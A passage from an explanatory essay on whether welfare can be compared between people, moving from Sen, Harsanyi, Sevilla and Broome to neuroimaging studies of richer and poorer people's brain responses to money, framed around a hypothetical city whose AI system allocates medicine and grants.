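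Sen classified the possibilities by what is comparable. He asked which changes to people's welfare numbers would lose no real information. A rule is legitimate only if it gives the same result after any of those changes. In the table, $u_i$ is person $i$'s number, and $a$ and $a_i$ are positive.

| What is comparable between people | Changes that lose no information | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
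| Nothing, and each scale is ordinal | A different increasing function for each person | Only rules based on rankings, which Arrow's theorem covers |
| Nothing, though each scale is cardinal | $a_i u_i + b_i$ | No escape from Arrow's theorem |
| Levels | The same increasing function for everybody | Helping whoever is worst off |
| Units | $a\,u_i + b_i$ | Choosing the largest sum of gains |
| Levels and units | $a\,u_i + b$ | Either of these, or a sum that gives extra weight to people lower in the order |

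If Ana gets the dose, she ends at 6 and Ben stays at 10. If Ben gets it, he ends at 13 and Ana stays at 4. If we take these numbers at face value, the total is higher if Ben gets the dose (17 against 16), but the worse-off person does better if Ana gets it (6 against 4).

If only levels are comparable, the city may replace every number with its logarithm. Ana is still worse off than Ben, so a rule that helps the worst off still gives her the dose. But the total is now also higher if she gets it, because $6 \times 10$ is more than $4 \times 13$, so the sum cannot be trusted. If only units are comparable, the city may add 20 to all of Ana's numbers and leave Ben's alone. Ben's gain is still one point larger than Ana's, so the total is still higher if he gets the dose. But Ben is now worse off than Ana, so the rule that helps the worst off gives the dose to him instead of her.

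A city that maximises the plain sum of welfare for a fixed group of people therefore needs to know how the size of one of Ben's points compares with one of Ana's, but not whether Ana is currently worse off than Ben. Giving priority to the worse off requires comparing their levels of welfare too. Some ways of giving priority, such as maximising the sum of the square roots of people's welfare, also require a shared zero.

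The comparison need not be exact either, as Sen pointed out. If the city knew only that $k$ was between 0.8 and 1.2, it could be sure that Ben would gain more.

### Similar causes, similar minds

The economist John Harsanyi thought that people could compare minds by considering what makes them differ. Ana and Ben, for example, have different tastes, upbringings and bodies. Harsanyi argued that once we allow for such differences, it is reasonable to assume that their basic psychological reactions are much the same. He called this assumption the similarity postulate.

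Let $V(x, c)$ be the satisfaction a person gets from situation $x$, where $c$ lists all the causes that shape her reactions. Under the postulate, $V$ is the same function for everyone. Ben's satisfaction with a situation is therefore what Ana's would be if the causes that shape his reactions had shaped hers, so comparing two people amounts to comparing two possible versions of one person.

Harsanyi defended the postulate as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. Gandjour (2024) calls this a pragmatic argument in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*. Harsanyi's argument is a good reply to Jevons. If two people have the same kind of body, history and illness, and behave in the same way, there is no cause to explain why one would feel a thousand times more than the other. The argument also answers the visitor in Robbins's example, who would have to explain what about his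 caste multiplies satisfaction by ten.

The postulate is less help when the causes do differ. Suppose Ben has a genetic variant that makes some of his neurons easier to excite. To allow for it, an observer has to know how much it changes the intensity of what he feels. People's choices cannot settle this, because

$$V'(x, c) = k(c)\,V(x, c)$$

fits everybody's choices exactly as well as $V$ does, whatever positive number $k(c)$ assigns to each set of causes. Simplicity favours setting $k(c)$ to 1 for two people who are nearly alike. It gives much weaker support when they differ in something that might plausibly affect how intensely they feel.

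In his philosophy thesis, *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, Vlaovic (2006) rejects Harsanyi's argument, partly because he finds the postulate implausible as it stands. But he thinks Harsanyi was right to look for the answer in how human minds work. Brain research might then provide information about welfare that people's choices leave out.

### The argument from brain states

In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, Sevilla (2009) gives the most direct argument that it could. The argument is as follows, with the city's calibration function added at the end.

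1. How well a person's life goes depends at least partly on positive and negative feelings about it.

2. Every type of mental state corresponds to a type of brain state, and one occurs if and only if the other does.

3. The correspondence extends to intensity. Two pains that differ even slightly must differ in the brain as well, so two people in the same brain state feel the same thing equally strongly.

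4. Scientists can observe brain states and discover which feelings they correspond to.

5. They can therefore tell, in principle, whether Ana or Ben feels more, and one calibration function will do for both.

The second and third steps draw on Farah's *Neuroethics and the Problem of Other Minds* (2008), which compares behaviour to an indicator light. Somebody can disconnect the light from what it indicates, or switch it on by other means, just as a person can hide a pain or act one out. The link between a mental state and a brain state is much tighter. Some philosophers think the two are identical, while others think the mental state "supervenes" on the brain state, which means it cannot change unless something physical changes. On either view, an exact copy of Ana's brain in the same state would feel what she feels.

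Few philosophers of mind would object to that. Sevilla thinks the argument conflicts with David Chalmers's view that a physical copy of a person could lack consciousness altogether. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because Chalmers holds only that such a copy is possible in principle. He accepts that the laws of nature in this world connect experience to the brain, and the city needs to rely only on those laws.

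The examples are less convincing than the principle. Farah and Sevilla both use the anterior cingulate cortex as their example of a brain area whose activity accompanies pain, and Sevilla writes that a person feels pain if and only if this area activates. But activity there also occurs without pain, so it cannot be the right type of brain state. Farah allows for this kind of error, noting that the activity seen in scans may not reflect the neural activity that matters.

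A more serious gap opens at the fifth step. Let $B$ be the complete state of a brain and $h$ the hedonic tone that goes with it. The earlier steps imply that $h = F(B)$, with the same $F$ for everyone. The city does not have $B$, however. It has a reading $r$, which summarises a small part of it. Write $c$ for everything about the brain that affects feeling and that the reading leaves out. Then

$$h = F(r, c)$$

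and Ben's calibration function is $f_{\text{Ben}}(r) = F(r, c_{\text{Ben}})$. It is the same as Ana's only if the differences between $c_{\text{Ben}}$ and $c_{\text{Ana}}$ don't matter. Every thought and feeling could correspond perfectly to a brain state, and one of Ben's points could still be worth half of Ana's.

The way scientists discover the correspondence creates a similar problem. Sevilla accepts that they must rely on what people say and do, and argues that reports are trustworthy enough in a well-designed experiment. If so, Ana's reports show which of her brain states are more painful for her, and Ben's do the same for him. But if both say "6", this does not show that they are in equal pain. To combine their reports into one scale, researchers have to apply Harsanyi's postulate to brains and assume that people with similar brains in similar states feel about the same.

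The assumption is much better supported in this form. Harsanyi's observer had to guess at the causes that make Ben different, but neuroscientists can measure some of them. The closer the match they find, the more arbitrary it becomes to suppose a large hidden difference. Sevilla thinks that reading minds precisely enough for such decisions may take centuries or longer. He also leaves open whether the strength of any single attitude could represent a person's overall well-being. If none could, scientists might establish that Ana is in more pain and Ben is lonelier without there being any fact about which of them is worse off.

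### How alike two brains must be

Farah acknowledges that no two brains are identical. She thinks people can suppose, at most, that mental states become less alike as brain states do, without knowing which physical similarities matter or how quickly mental similarity declines.

One obvious difference between people is size. Vlaovic asks readers to imagine a small child and an American football player who weighs over 150 kilograms. The player's brain might release more dopamine over something he barely wants than the child's does over something she desperately wants. Someone who compared them by counting dopamine molecules would then wrongly conclude that the player's desire was stronger. Differences in the number of neurons could cause a similar error. If Ben's brain used two neurons, firing in step, wherever Ana's used one, a device that counted spikes would give him twice her score, although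 it is far from obvious that he would feel twice as much.

Vlaovic's solution uses the philosopher Tim Schroeder's theory that the strength of a desire is the power of the brain's reward signal to change connections between neurons. The signal responds to prediction errors, so to measure how much Jack wants the last stamp for his collection, researchers would convince him that he was unlikely to get it, give it to him, and see how much his neural connections could change. They would then place the result on a scale from the smallest to the largest change that any reward signal could produce in his brain. If Mary's desire for a postgraduate degree fell at the same point on her own scale, the two desires would be equally strong, even if her brain changed one and a half times as much as his.

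This removes the effect of size, but it treats everyone's strongest possible desire as equally strong. Mary's larger change could just as well mean that her desire is stronger. Both interpretations fit all the measurements, so the measurements give no reason to choose one over the other. The method would also measure wanting rather than pleasure, which suits Vlaovic, who defines utility as the satisfaction of desires, but not a hedonist.

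People's brains are also wired differently, and some evidence suggests that this may matter, since some of the differences in people's pain ratings do not match differences in their brain activation. People may use the rating scale differently, or some may feel more pain than others at the same level of activation. In the second case, a single calibration function would be wrong for many people.

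Many philosophers accept multiple realisability, the view that physically different states can realise the same mental state. The usual reason is functionalism, which holds that a state is a pain because of its role, meaning its causes and effects. On this view, Ana and Ben could have equally bad pains in quite different neurons, so researchers would have to match their brain states by role rather than by tissue. But the role of an intense pain is to hold attention, crowd out other thoughts and outweigh other desires, and these are all relations within one mind. If everything Ben felt were half as intense, his pains would still outweigh his other desires exactly as they do now. A strict functionalist may conclude that such a halving would make no difference, and that Jevons's thousandfold mind is impossible. Anyone who thinks it would make a difference has to work out which physical details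 determine intensity.

Ben feeling everything half as intensely as Ana is more plausible than his feelings being inverted. If his mildest pains felt like Ana's agonies and his worst like her mild ones, he would ignore agony and scream over mild pain, which would break the usual link between how bad a pain feels and how much a person wants it to stop. Halving all his feelings keeps that link intact. Nothing in Ben's behaviour would reveal the halving, and it could depend on any difference between the two brains that researchers hadn't yet shown to be irrelevant.

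The city has to decide how finely to sort brain states into types. If two states belong to the same type only when they match neuron for neuron, the third step of the argument is secure, but Ana and Ben will never be in the same type of state. They will often share a type as broad as "strong activity in the pain network", but nobody has shown that they then feel equally bad. A useful type would fall between these two, including the features that affect how intense a feeling is and ignoring the rest.

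Farah points out that one could in principle find those features by altering human brains, including one's own, in every respect in which brains differ, though she adds that this is not even remotely possible in practice. But illness, surgery and ageing make some of these changes. Suppose Ana's and Ben's brains differ in a feature that a certain operation changes. If patients consistently said that a pinprick felt the same before and after the operation, the feature would probably not explain much of any difference in how a pinprick feels to Ana and Ben. Each patient would be comparing two brain states they had experienced themselves, which nobody can do across two people. But they would be relying on memory, and the operation might have altered the scale on which they remember pain.

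Sevilla mentions the more exotic possibility of reconstructing some of one person's brain states in another's. But if Ana received Ben's pain this way and found it mild, she could not tell whether it was mild for Ben or her own brain had weakened it.

### Giving everyone the same range

Economists and philosophers have also looked for formulas that would put people on one scale without settling how their brains compare. The best known, the zero-one rule, assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome, 1 to their best, and values in between to the rest. A related method rescales each person's numbers so that everyone's numbers have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average.

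Suppose Ana's readings can range from 0 to 10, and Ben's from 0 to 20. Over an ordinary year, the standard deviation of their readings is 2 for Ana and 2.5 for Ben.

| Method | What it assumes | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Who gets the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | One point is worth the same to both | 2 | 3 | Ben |
| Same range | The distance from worst to best is the same for both | 2/10 = 0.20 | 3/20 = 0.15 | Ana |
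| Same variance | Their welfare varies equally over the year | 2/2 = 1.0 | 3/2.5 = 1.2 | Ben |

Each method is easy to apply, but each sets $k$ using an assumption about the two people that could be false. Sevilla objects that the zero-one rule counts two people as equally well off when each has the best thing they could choose, even if one is depressed and the other is happy. He also imagines Mack and Jenny, who would make the same choice between any two options even though Mack is persistently happier, so information about their choices can't reveal the difference.

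Equalising the variance of people's readings also has awkward results. A woman with violent migraines has readings that swing widely, so the method scales them down, and relieving her pain counts for less than it otherwise would. For someone whose feelings hardly vary, the method counts small improvements as large gains.

One can defend these methods as fair. On that view, the zero-one rule gives everybody the same influence over the decision, much as each voter has one vote, and the man's depression doesn't show that the rule is wrong. But the city would then be aiming to divide influence equally rather than to produce the most welfare.

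John Broome's method, which Sevilla accepts as correct, relies on matches instead of extremes. If two lives are alike in every feature that makes a life good, they are equally good, whoever lives them. Two such matches are enough to connect two cardinal scales. Suppose Ana at 2 is exactly as well off as Ben at 4, and Ana at 8 as well off as Ben at 16. Twelve of Ben's points then cover the same distance as six of hers:

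$$k = \frac{8 - 2}{16 - 4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The medicine would take Ben from 5 to 6.5 on Ana's scale, so Ana should have it. Dreamless sleep might be one match between them, since neither feels anything then. A second is harder to find because, as Sevilla points out, the features that have to match include people's feelings about their lives.

### Imagining other people's lives

In daily life, people seem to find such matches by imagination, as Harsanyi thought. On his account, a nurse with one dose would imagine being in Ana's circumstances with Ana's tastes and background, then do the same for Ben, and judge how much each would gain. She would multiply Ben's utility by a conversion ratio, her estimate of $k$, to put it in the same unit as Ana's. With a ratio of 0.5 she would give the dose to Ana, while a colleague who settled on 0.8 would give it to Ben.

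The nurse can't work out which ratio is right from Ben's own utilities, which is one of Gandjour's objections. Sevilla argues that perfect sympathy can mean two things, and that neither helps. If it means the nurse would choose for Ben exactly as he chooses for himself, she has learned his preferences but not how strongly he feels. If it means she experiences what he experiences, the method assumes the access to other minds that it was supposed to provide. Vlaovic adds that he doesn't remember ever comparing people in Harsanyi's way, and doubts that everybody does.

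Gandjour reviews some newer models and finds that they have the same difficulty. Donald Davidson argued that understanding anyone involves comparing minds, because people make sense of others' behaviour by projecting some of their own mental states onto them. Ruth Weintraub replied that this only requires an interpreter to put everyone's utilities in the same interval. For Ana and Ben, that would amount to the zero-one rule, and Ana would get the dose.

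Mauro Rossi tried to repair Davidson's argument. He argued that people interpret each other by relying on a principle of similarity, the belief that others would form the same preferences in the same circumstances. If that belief is justified, so are comparisons. The principle implies that Ben would gain what Ana gains if he were in exactly her situation. But he is not, and Gandjour objects that Rossi's account does not yield amounts that are comparable across different circumstances. In Gandjour's view, it yields at most ratios. We could know that the medicine makes Ana's welfare 1.5 times what it was and Ben's 1.3 times, without knowing whose gain is larger. A more basic worry is that the belief in similarity might be false, even if people cannot understand each other without it.

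Matthew Adler replaces empathy with sympathy. His observer considers Ana's and Ben's outcomes while caring about each of them without reservation, rather than imagining being either one. This avoids an odd feature of Harsanyi's method, which may require someone born in 1980 to imagine having been born in the first century BC. Gandjour objects that if the observer defers to what Ana and Ben want for themselves, sympathy leads to the same ranking as empathy. If she overrides their wishes for their own good, she needs a theory to justify it, and Adler has not supplied one. Either way, she cannot work out from her concern for them how many of Ben's points equal one of Ana's.

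Imagination still has some value as evidence. A nurse who has watched a thousand patients recover knows a lot about what pain does to people. When she and her colleagues agree that one patient is suffering far more than another, they are probably right. Their judgment would be much less reliable if the answer depended on whether $k$ was 0.6 or 0.7.

### Is there a fact to know?

Jevons worried that nobody can find the true value of $k$. A deeper doubt is that $k$ may not have a true value.

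*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* argues that comparing welfare is hard because people are different subjects, not because their minds are hidden from each other. In its view, even complete access to two people's minds would not settle how their welfare compares. A thermometer for utility would not help either, because having a certain utility is not relevantly like having a fever.

This argument is persuasive for decision utility but less so for hedonic tone. Economists measure the strength of Ben's desire for the medicine by what he would give up or risk to get it. That measure relates his own options to one another, so there may be no further quantity to compare with Ana's. A migraine, however, seems to have an intensity whether or not the person compares it with anything. Hardly anyone doubts that a man having a kidney-stone attack feels worse than a woman with an itchy elbow.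 If that is true, at least some comparisons between people are meaningful.

The correspondence between minds and brains helps more with the doubt about whether comparisons between people can be true than with the doubt about whether we can know them. If hedonic tone depends on the brain by the same laws in everyone, any fact about how Ben's pain compares with Ana's depends on physical facts that scientists could in principle study. Vlaovic likewise argues that true comparisons are possible but says little about how people could come to know them.

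The facts about the two brains might also determine only that $k$, the value of one of Ben's points measured in Ana's points, is between 0.4 and 0.9. It would then be true that Ben's 3 points are worth more than 1 of Ana's, but neither true nor false that they are worth more than 2.

The city should act differently depending on which doubt is correct. If $k$ has a true value that nobody knows, the city can try to work with probabilities, although this is harder than it sounds. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that $k$ is 1/2 and a 40 percent chance that it is 1. Measured in Ana's points, Ben's expected gain is

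$$3 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1) = 2.1$$

which is more than Ana's 2, so Ben should get the dose. Measured in Ben's points, one of Ana's is worth 2 or 1, and her expected gain is

$$2 \times (0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1) = 3.2$$

which is more than Ben's 3, so Ana should get it. The evidence is the same in both calculations. Using Ana's points treats the value of her point as fixed and Ben's as uncertain, and using Ben's points does the reverse. To choose between them, the city has to know whose point is the more reliable measure of welfare, which is close to what it was trying to find out.

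If $k$ has no true value, it makes no sense to assign probabilities to its value, and any number the AI system's code uses for it reflects a decision about how much each person's points should count. Robbins would then advise treating people as equals and admitting that this is a convention. The city would still have to decide whether to treat the value of a point as equal for everyone, which would give Ben the medicine, or the distance from worst to best, which would give it to Ana.

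## Brain responses to money in richer and poorer people

Most people believe that a hundred euros does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. If brain readings could confirm this and measure the difference, a city could use them to decide who should get a grant. Money is therefore an obvious test of the fourth premise, and researchers have studied it more than any other case.

Economists explain the belief by diminishing marginal utility, their name for Edgeworth's assumption that pleasure grows more slowly as means increase. Write $u(w)$ for the welfare of someone with income $w$. A small grant of $m$ then adds about

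$$u'(w)\,m$$

where $u'(w)$, the marginal utility of money, falls as income rises. A common choice for $u$ is the logarithm, which makes the gain $m/w$. Suppose Ana earns €20,000 a year and Ben earns €60,000. A grant of €100 adds 0.005 to Ana's welfare, three times as much as it would add to Ben's. But this calculation uses the same $u$ for both of them, which was Robbins's objection to the argument for redistribution. If Ben felt everything four times as intensely, he would gain more than Ana despite being three times richer.

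Within one individual, brain signals seem to follow marginal utility. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, used gambles to work out how much two monkeys valued different amounts of reward. The value rose faster and faster for small rewards, then more slowly for larger ones, and the monkeys' dopamine responses followed the same curve. This doesn't show whether an extra unit of reward is worth more to one monkey than to the other, which is the comparison the city would need to make between Ana and Ben.

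### Learning for a 20-pence coin

Philippe Tobler and colleagues at the University of Cambridge compared richer and poorer people in a small experiment published in *Neuron* in 2007. According to Scientific American's *Money Talks*, 14 people watched abstract shapes on a screen for three seconds each. After each shape, they saw either a picture of a 20-pence coin or a scrambled image. One shape always came before the coin, and participants could take home 20 pence if they learned to predict when the coin would appear.

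The poorer participants learned which shape mattered within about 12 trials, while the richer ones took about 35. The researchers then repeated the experiment in an fMRI scanner without asking for any response, because preparing to move also activates the striatum. Activity in the midbrain and striatum increased more in the poorer participants. Tobler thought this challenged the view that economists cannot compare utility between people, though he added that such comparisons may be easier with money because it is on an absolute scale. The coin's value is on an absolute scale, but that does not put the brain's response to it on one.

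The result matches what marginal utility would predict, but the experiment measured learning, and people can learn quickly for other reasons. The participants with no income were students, who may have wealthy parents and plenty of practice at learning arbitrary rules. Bank balances in the group ranged from nothing to just under $6,000, so nobody had large savings.

Learning can also produce extra brain activity in poorer people for reasons not obviously connected to the value of money. *The Impact of Social Disparity on Prefrontal Function in Childhood* found that children from poorer families had more activity than children from richer ones as they learned new rules, in several regions including the basal ganglia, which contain the striatum. Only a difference in the prefrontal cortex remained significant under a stricter statistical test, so the evidence for the basal ganglia is weak, but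 it makes the effort of learning a possible explanation for Tobler's result.

Fourteen people is also a very small sample for studying differences between people. In 2022 Scott Marek, Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues analysed scans of about 50,000 people and argued in *Nature* that links between brains and personal characteristics are usually so weak that studies need thousands of participants to find them reliably. If the true correlation between poverty and the brain's response to money were 0.24, a study of 14 people would detect it only about one time in eight, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to pass the usual test of statistical significance in a group that small. Any study that did detect it would report a correlation more than twice as strong as the true one. The true correlation in Tobler's experiment may have been higher than 0.24, since he used a task designed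 to activate particular brain regions, but a sample of 14 is too small to establish that.

### A guessing game with teenagers

A larger study found a difference in the opposite direction. Decker, Meisler and colleagues (2024) scanned 114 people aged 12 to 14 for *Striatal and Behavioral Responses to Reward Vary by Socioeconomic Status in Adolescents*. They recruited participants from families with different incomes and levels of parental education, according to Maryland Today's *Brains of Children From Less Affluent Backgrounds Show Lower Response to Rewards*.

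The teenagers guessed whether the next number, between 1 and 9, would be higher or lower than 5. A correct guess earned a dollar and a wrong one cost 50 cents. The researchers secretly fixed the results so that everyone had some periods with many wins and others with few. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that everyone ended up with the same winnings, so differences in luck cannot explain differences in their brain responses.

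The striatum was more active in the generous periods than in the meagre ones, but this difference was smaller in teenagers from poorer families. Their striatum also responded less when they guessed correctly. Teenagers generally answered faster when wins were frequent and paused after a win, especially when wins were rare. Those from poorer families sped up less when wins were frequent and slowed down less after rare wins. Because this behaviour matches the brain data, the weaker brain response is unlikely to be only an effect of blood vessels or of how the researchers analysed the scans.

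*Emerging ecophenotype*, a paper on adolescents who had experienced sexual abuse, cites further studies of children, adolescents and adults in which the striatum responded less to rewards after adversity. These results and Tobler's could both be right if being short of cash makes people more responsive to money, while growing up in hardship makes them less so. Tobler's participants differed in their own savings and income, whereas Decker's differed in family background. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the effect of being short of cash comes from only 14 people.

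### Japan's Moonshot project

The Japanese project that seeks comparable brain indicators of happiness has made the most ambitious claim about money. Kenji Matsumoto, a professor at Tamagawa University, manages the project as part of the state's Moonshot research programme. It tries to measure feelings of pleasure, which it connects with well-being, and of aspiration, which it connects with agency. JST describes agency as living in a way one has decided on for oneself. By 2027, the project aims to identify brain activity related to aspiration and to build a virtual-reality system that helps people discover what gives them pleasure and aspiration. By 2032, it aims to have the new method of evaluating policies. Two of its five teams work with animals.

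The work on money began with an experiment that Kaosu Matsumori, Matsumoto and two colleagues presented in 2021 in a preprint and a conference poster, *Interpersonal comparison of utility based on neuroimaging*. They scanned people playing gambling games. Activity in the medial frontal region, on the inner surface near the front of the brain, followed changes in expected utility. The same sum of money produced a larger response in people with lower household incomes.

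The team then looked for the effect in a much larger set of scans. In its report up to fiscal year 2022, JST said the team was using data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a large American study of children, to examine the regions from the 2021 experiment. A year later, JST said the ABCD data showed that the marginal utility of money falls as income rises. In the next report, up to fiscal year 2024, JST refers to "several thousand individuals" but does not name the study they took part in. It says poorer people showed less desire for money but stronger brain responses to receiving it, which it interprets as more pleasure. JST concludes that the findings challenge the assumption in cost-benefit analysis that one yen is worth the same to everyone.

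The claim about money does not seem to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. JST cites journal articles for the project's research on human neurons and on monkeys, but none for this claim. Without a published study, people outside the project cannot check how large the difference was, how the team defined desire, or whether it accounted for other differences between richer and poorer participants.

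The several thousand people are probably ABCD children, because the two earlier reports describe the same analysis with ABCD data. If so, most of them were first scanned at nine or ten, and "economically disadvantaged individuals" means children whose parents are poor. An extra $5 may matter a great deal to a parent who is behind on the rent, but its value to a ten-year-old depends more on her pocket money and what her friends can buy. The team would have to show the same difference in adults before applying the result to them.

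*A prospective investigation of youth alcohol experimentation and reward responsivity* describes the game that ABCD children play in the scanner. The child sees a symbol that shows whether she can win 20 cents or $5, avoid losing one of those amounts, or play with no money at stake. After a delay, she has to press a button at the right moment, and then she learns the result. In the Japanese analysis, "desire" probably refers to brain activity during the delay, and "pleasure" to brain activity after the result.

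Researchers also have to decide what to compare a win with. Demidenko, Weigard and colleagues (2021), in *Interactions between methodological and interindividual variability*, examined how this choice affects links between behaviour and brain activity in the same kind of game. Suppose a poorer and a richer child have these responses:

| Result | Poorer child | Richer child |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 8 | 7 |
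| No money at stake | 4 | 2 |
| Missed win | 5 | 5 |
| Win minus no money at stake | 4 | 5 |
| Win minus missed win | 3 | 2 |

The richer child shows a larger response to winning than the poorer child if the researchers subtract each child's response when no money is at stake, but a smaller one if they subtract the response to a missed win. Either subtraction is defensible, so the researchers would need to publish the comparison they used and show that other comparisons give the same result.

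Using MEG, the project also found more brain activity when people could choose freely than when they had to take a particular option. JST suggests that this difference could be used to measure the happiness people get from having a choice. But making a choice also takes thought, which could increase brain activity even in someone who would rather not choose.

### One set of weights for everyone

JST's latest report calculates happiness from money as a weighted sum of activity across many brain regions, the same kind of formula used in Wager and colleagues' pain decoder. Suppose there are only two regions, with weights of 2 and 1. When Ana receives €100, her activity levels are 3 and 1, which gives a reading of $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 7$. Ben's levels are 2 and 1, so his reading is 5, and Ana appears to gain more.

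But this comparison assumes that the same weights are right for both. Ben's correct weights might be 3 and 1.5. The first region would still count twice as much as the second, but all of Ben's activity would stand for 1.5 times as much welfare. His reading would then be 7.5, higher than Ana's.

Researchers can test whether the relative weights are the same in different people by training a model on one group and checking whether it predicts which of two sums someone outside it prefers, or which win that person rates as more pleasant. They cannot test the overall size of Ben's weights this way, because neither his choices nor his ratings reveal it.

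JST also says the team used prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, to confirm that utility is comparable between people. But a model of choice also cannot show how one person's unit of utility compares with another's. By giving everyone the same weights, the researchers assumed that the units are equal. The stronger responses in poorer people may be real differences in brain activity, but they show a difference in welfare only if that assumption is true.

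If feelings correspond to types of brain state, as Sevilla argues, the assumption is still a reasonable starting point for two very similar brains. But the groups compared here have lived in different circumstances, and their brains may differ in ways that affect the right weights.

The researchers in the 2021 experiment checked the brain signals against estimates by "impartial spectators", people with no stake in the matter, of how much pleasure richer and poorer people would get from money. The ratio between these estimates matched the ratio between the two groups' brain signals. The check could have failed, because the brain signals could have differed by far more than the spectators expected, or in the other direction. But the spectators couldn't observe anyone's pleasure directly. They may have relied on the common belief that money pleases the poor more, which JST describes as the background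 to the research. If that belief overstates the difference, the brain signals matched an overestimate.

### Why richer and poorer people might respond differently

Marginal utility is the simplest explanation for stronger responses in poorer people. It would fit Tobler's result and the project's finding about receiving money. But it also implies that poorer people want an extra dollar more, and JST reports that they desired money less. Defenders could reply that the brain handles wanting and liking separately, so money might give a poorer person more pleasure without her wanting it more. Marginal utility would still not explain why Decker's poorer teenagers responded less to winning.

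Another explanation is that people learn from experience how often good things happen to them. Gabrieli suggested to MIT News that teenagers in poorer families may be less hopeful after a win because rewards have been less reliable in their lives. Romeo told Maryland Today that children who grow up where rewards are scarce may be more sceptical of them.

Low expectations could produce the Japanese result even if a dollar were worth the same to every child. In a simple model, brain activity before the outcome follows the amount a child expects to win, $E$, and activity after it follows the surprise, $R - E$, where $R$ is the amount she receives. Suppose two children can each win $5, but one expects to win half the time and the other only one time in five.

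| | Richer child | Poorer child |
|---|---|---|
| Expected winnings ($E$) | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| Surprise after a $5 win ($R - E$) | $2.50 | $4.00 |

The poorer child would show less "desire" before the result and more "pleasure" after it. She might really be happier at that moment, since momentary happiness also depends on surprise in Rutledge and colleagues' equation. But if a city concluded that money was worth more to her and paid her a monthly grant, she would come to expect it, and her response would shrink.

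The same explanation doesn't easily account for Decker's result. If poorer teenagers expected to win less often, each win should have surprised them more and produced a stronger response, but it produced a weaker one. The explanation could still hold if the striatum also tracks how much reward a whole period brings, and if people who don't trust a lucky run respond less to it. That may be right, but the explanation would then fit both stronger and weaker responses, so neither would be much evidence for it.

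In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007), pairs of people did the same task for money in adjacent scanners, and each person's brain response to a payment depended partly on what the other earned. A poor child among rich classmates may therefore respond to a dollar differently from an equally poor child whose classmates are also poor.

The differences might also have little to do with money. Children in poorer families may sleep less or live with more stress, either of which could change their brain activity in many kinds of task. *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for this. It linked 649 facts about the lives and abilities of the same ABCD children to the thickness of their brains' outer layer and to their brain activity at rest. Of the 40 facts with the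 strongest links to resting activity, 37 concerned family or neighbourhood circumstances, and the other three concerned sleep and screen time.

The strongest links with poverty were in regions that control movement and process sensation. The pattern closely resembled the one for short sleep, and the two maps had a correlation of 0.86. It also resembled the effects of stimulant drugs and the distribution of receptors for norepinephrine, a chemical involved in arousal. A second group of ABCD children had much the same links, and the pattern also appeared in 32,572 British adults.

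The people in these scans were not winning money, so the scans cannot show that sleep or stress explains the results of Decker or the Japanese team, and they do not prove that poor sleep causes the pattern. The differences were also mostly outside the frontal and parietal regions involved in complex thought, which is somewhat reassuring for a measure that relies partly on the prefrontal cortex.

Marek and colleagues did find one problem that could easily affect a happiness decoder. Their models, trained to predict children's IQ from brain scans, predicted the children's socioeconomic circumstances better than their IQ. When the researchers trained such models only on children from richer neighbourhoods, the models stopped working. They had been relying on signs of poverty to predict IQ. A happiness decoder trained on people with different incomes might likewise base a poor resident's reading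 on her brain's resemblance to those of other poor people, regardless of how she felt.

MIT notes that children from poorer families are more likely to have depression and anxiety. According to the research reviewed in *I Knew You Weren't Going to Like Me!*, depression goes with weaker brain responses to winning money, while anxiety goes with stronger ones. A group of poorer children could therefore respond more or less strongly than richer children, depending on which condition was more common among them. Stress may also affect responses to reward. *Altered reward processing following an acute social stressor in adolescents* (Lincoln, Pisoni and colleagues, 2019) found changes after a single unpleasant social experience. *Exposure to community violence as a mechanism linking neighborhood socioeconomic disadvantage* (Westerman, Suarez and colleagues, 2024) examined violence as another possible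 link between poor neighbourhoods and these responses.

The baseline for the fMRI signal may also vary with income. *Wealthier men show higher metabolism in brain regions controlling reward and stress* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a Korean study in which middle-aged men with higher family incomes used more glucose in the two main parts of the striatum. If their baseline activity is higher, the same percentage change in signal may not mean the same thing in richer men as in poorer men.

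An experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers could recruit poor families, give large grants to a randomly chosen group of them, and scan members of all the families several times over the following years. If poverty increases responses through marginal utility, the grants should weaken them fairly soon. If low expectations are responsible, the responses should change more slowly, as people learn that the payments are reliable. If the cause is poor sleep or stress, responses should change mainly in families whose sleep or stress improves, and the change should also appear in tasks without rewards. The researchers would still be assuming that the same reading means the same amount of welfare in different people.

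### Who would get the grant

Suppose the city can give €500 to each of 1,000 households in either a poor district or a rich one. Its AI system uses the brain's response to money to measure welfare, so it has to predict which district's residents would respond more. Its prediction depends on which result it uses.

| Source | People studied | Measure | Response in poorer people | District that gets the grants |
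|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobler and colleagues | 14 people with different savings and incomes | Midbrain and striatum while learning to predict a coin | Stronger | Poor |
| Decker and colleagues | 114 people aged 12 to 14 | Striatum while winning and losing money | Weaker | Rich |
| JST, on pleasure | Several thousand, probably children | Prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia and other regions after receiving money | Stronger | Poor |
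| JST, on desire | The same people | Brain activity related to wanting money | Weaker | Rich |

The system would give all the money to the district with the higher predicted total, even though the evidence is mixed. If it predicted an average gain of 5.1 points in the rich district and 5.0 in the poor one, the totals would be 5,100 and 5,000, and the rich district would get all €500,000. A small change in the decoder could then move the whole amount to the poor district.

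Basing policy on Decker's result would be particularly troubling if hardship causes the weaker responses. Poor children would get less because poverty had made them less responsive to money, and staying poor might make them even less responsive. A hedonist could object that such a policy judges a grant by a child's short-term response rather than by her pleasure over a lifetime. If the grant gradually restored her ability to enjoy things, its total benefit could be very large even though her first response was weak.

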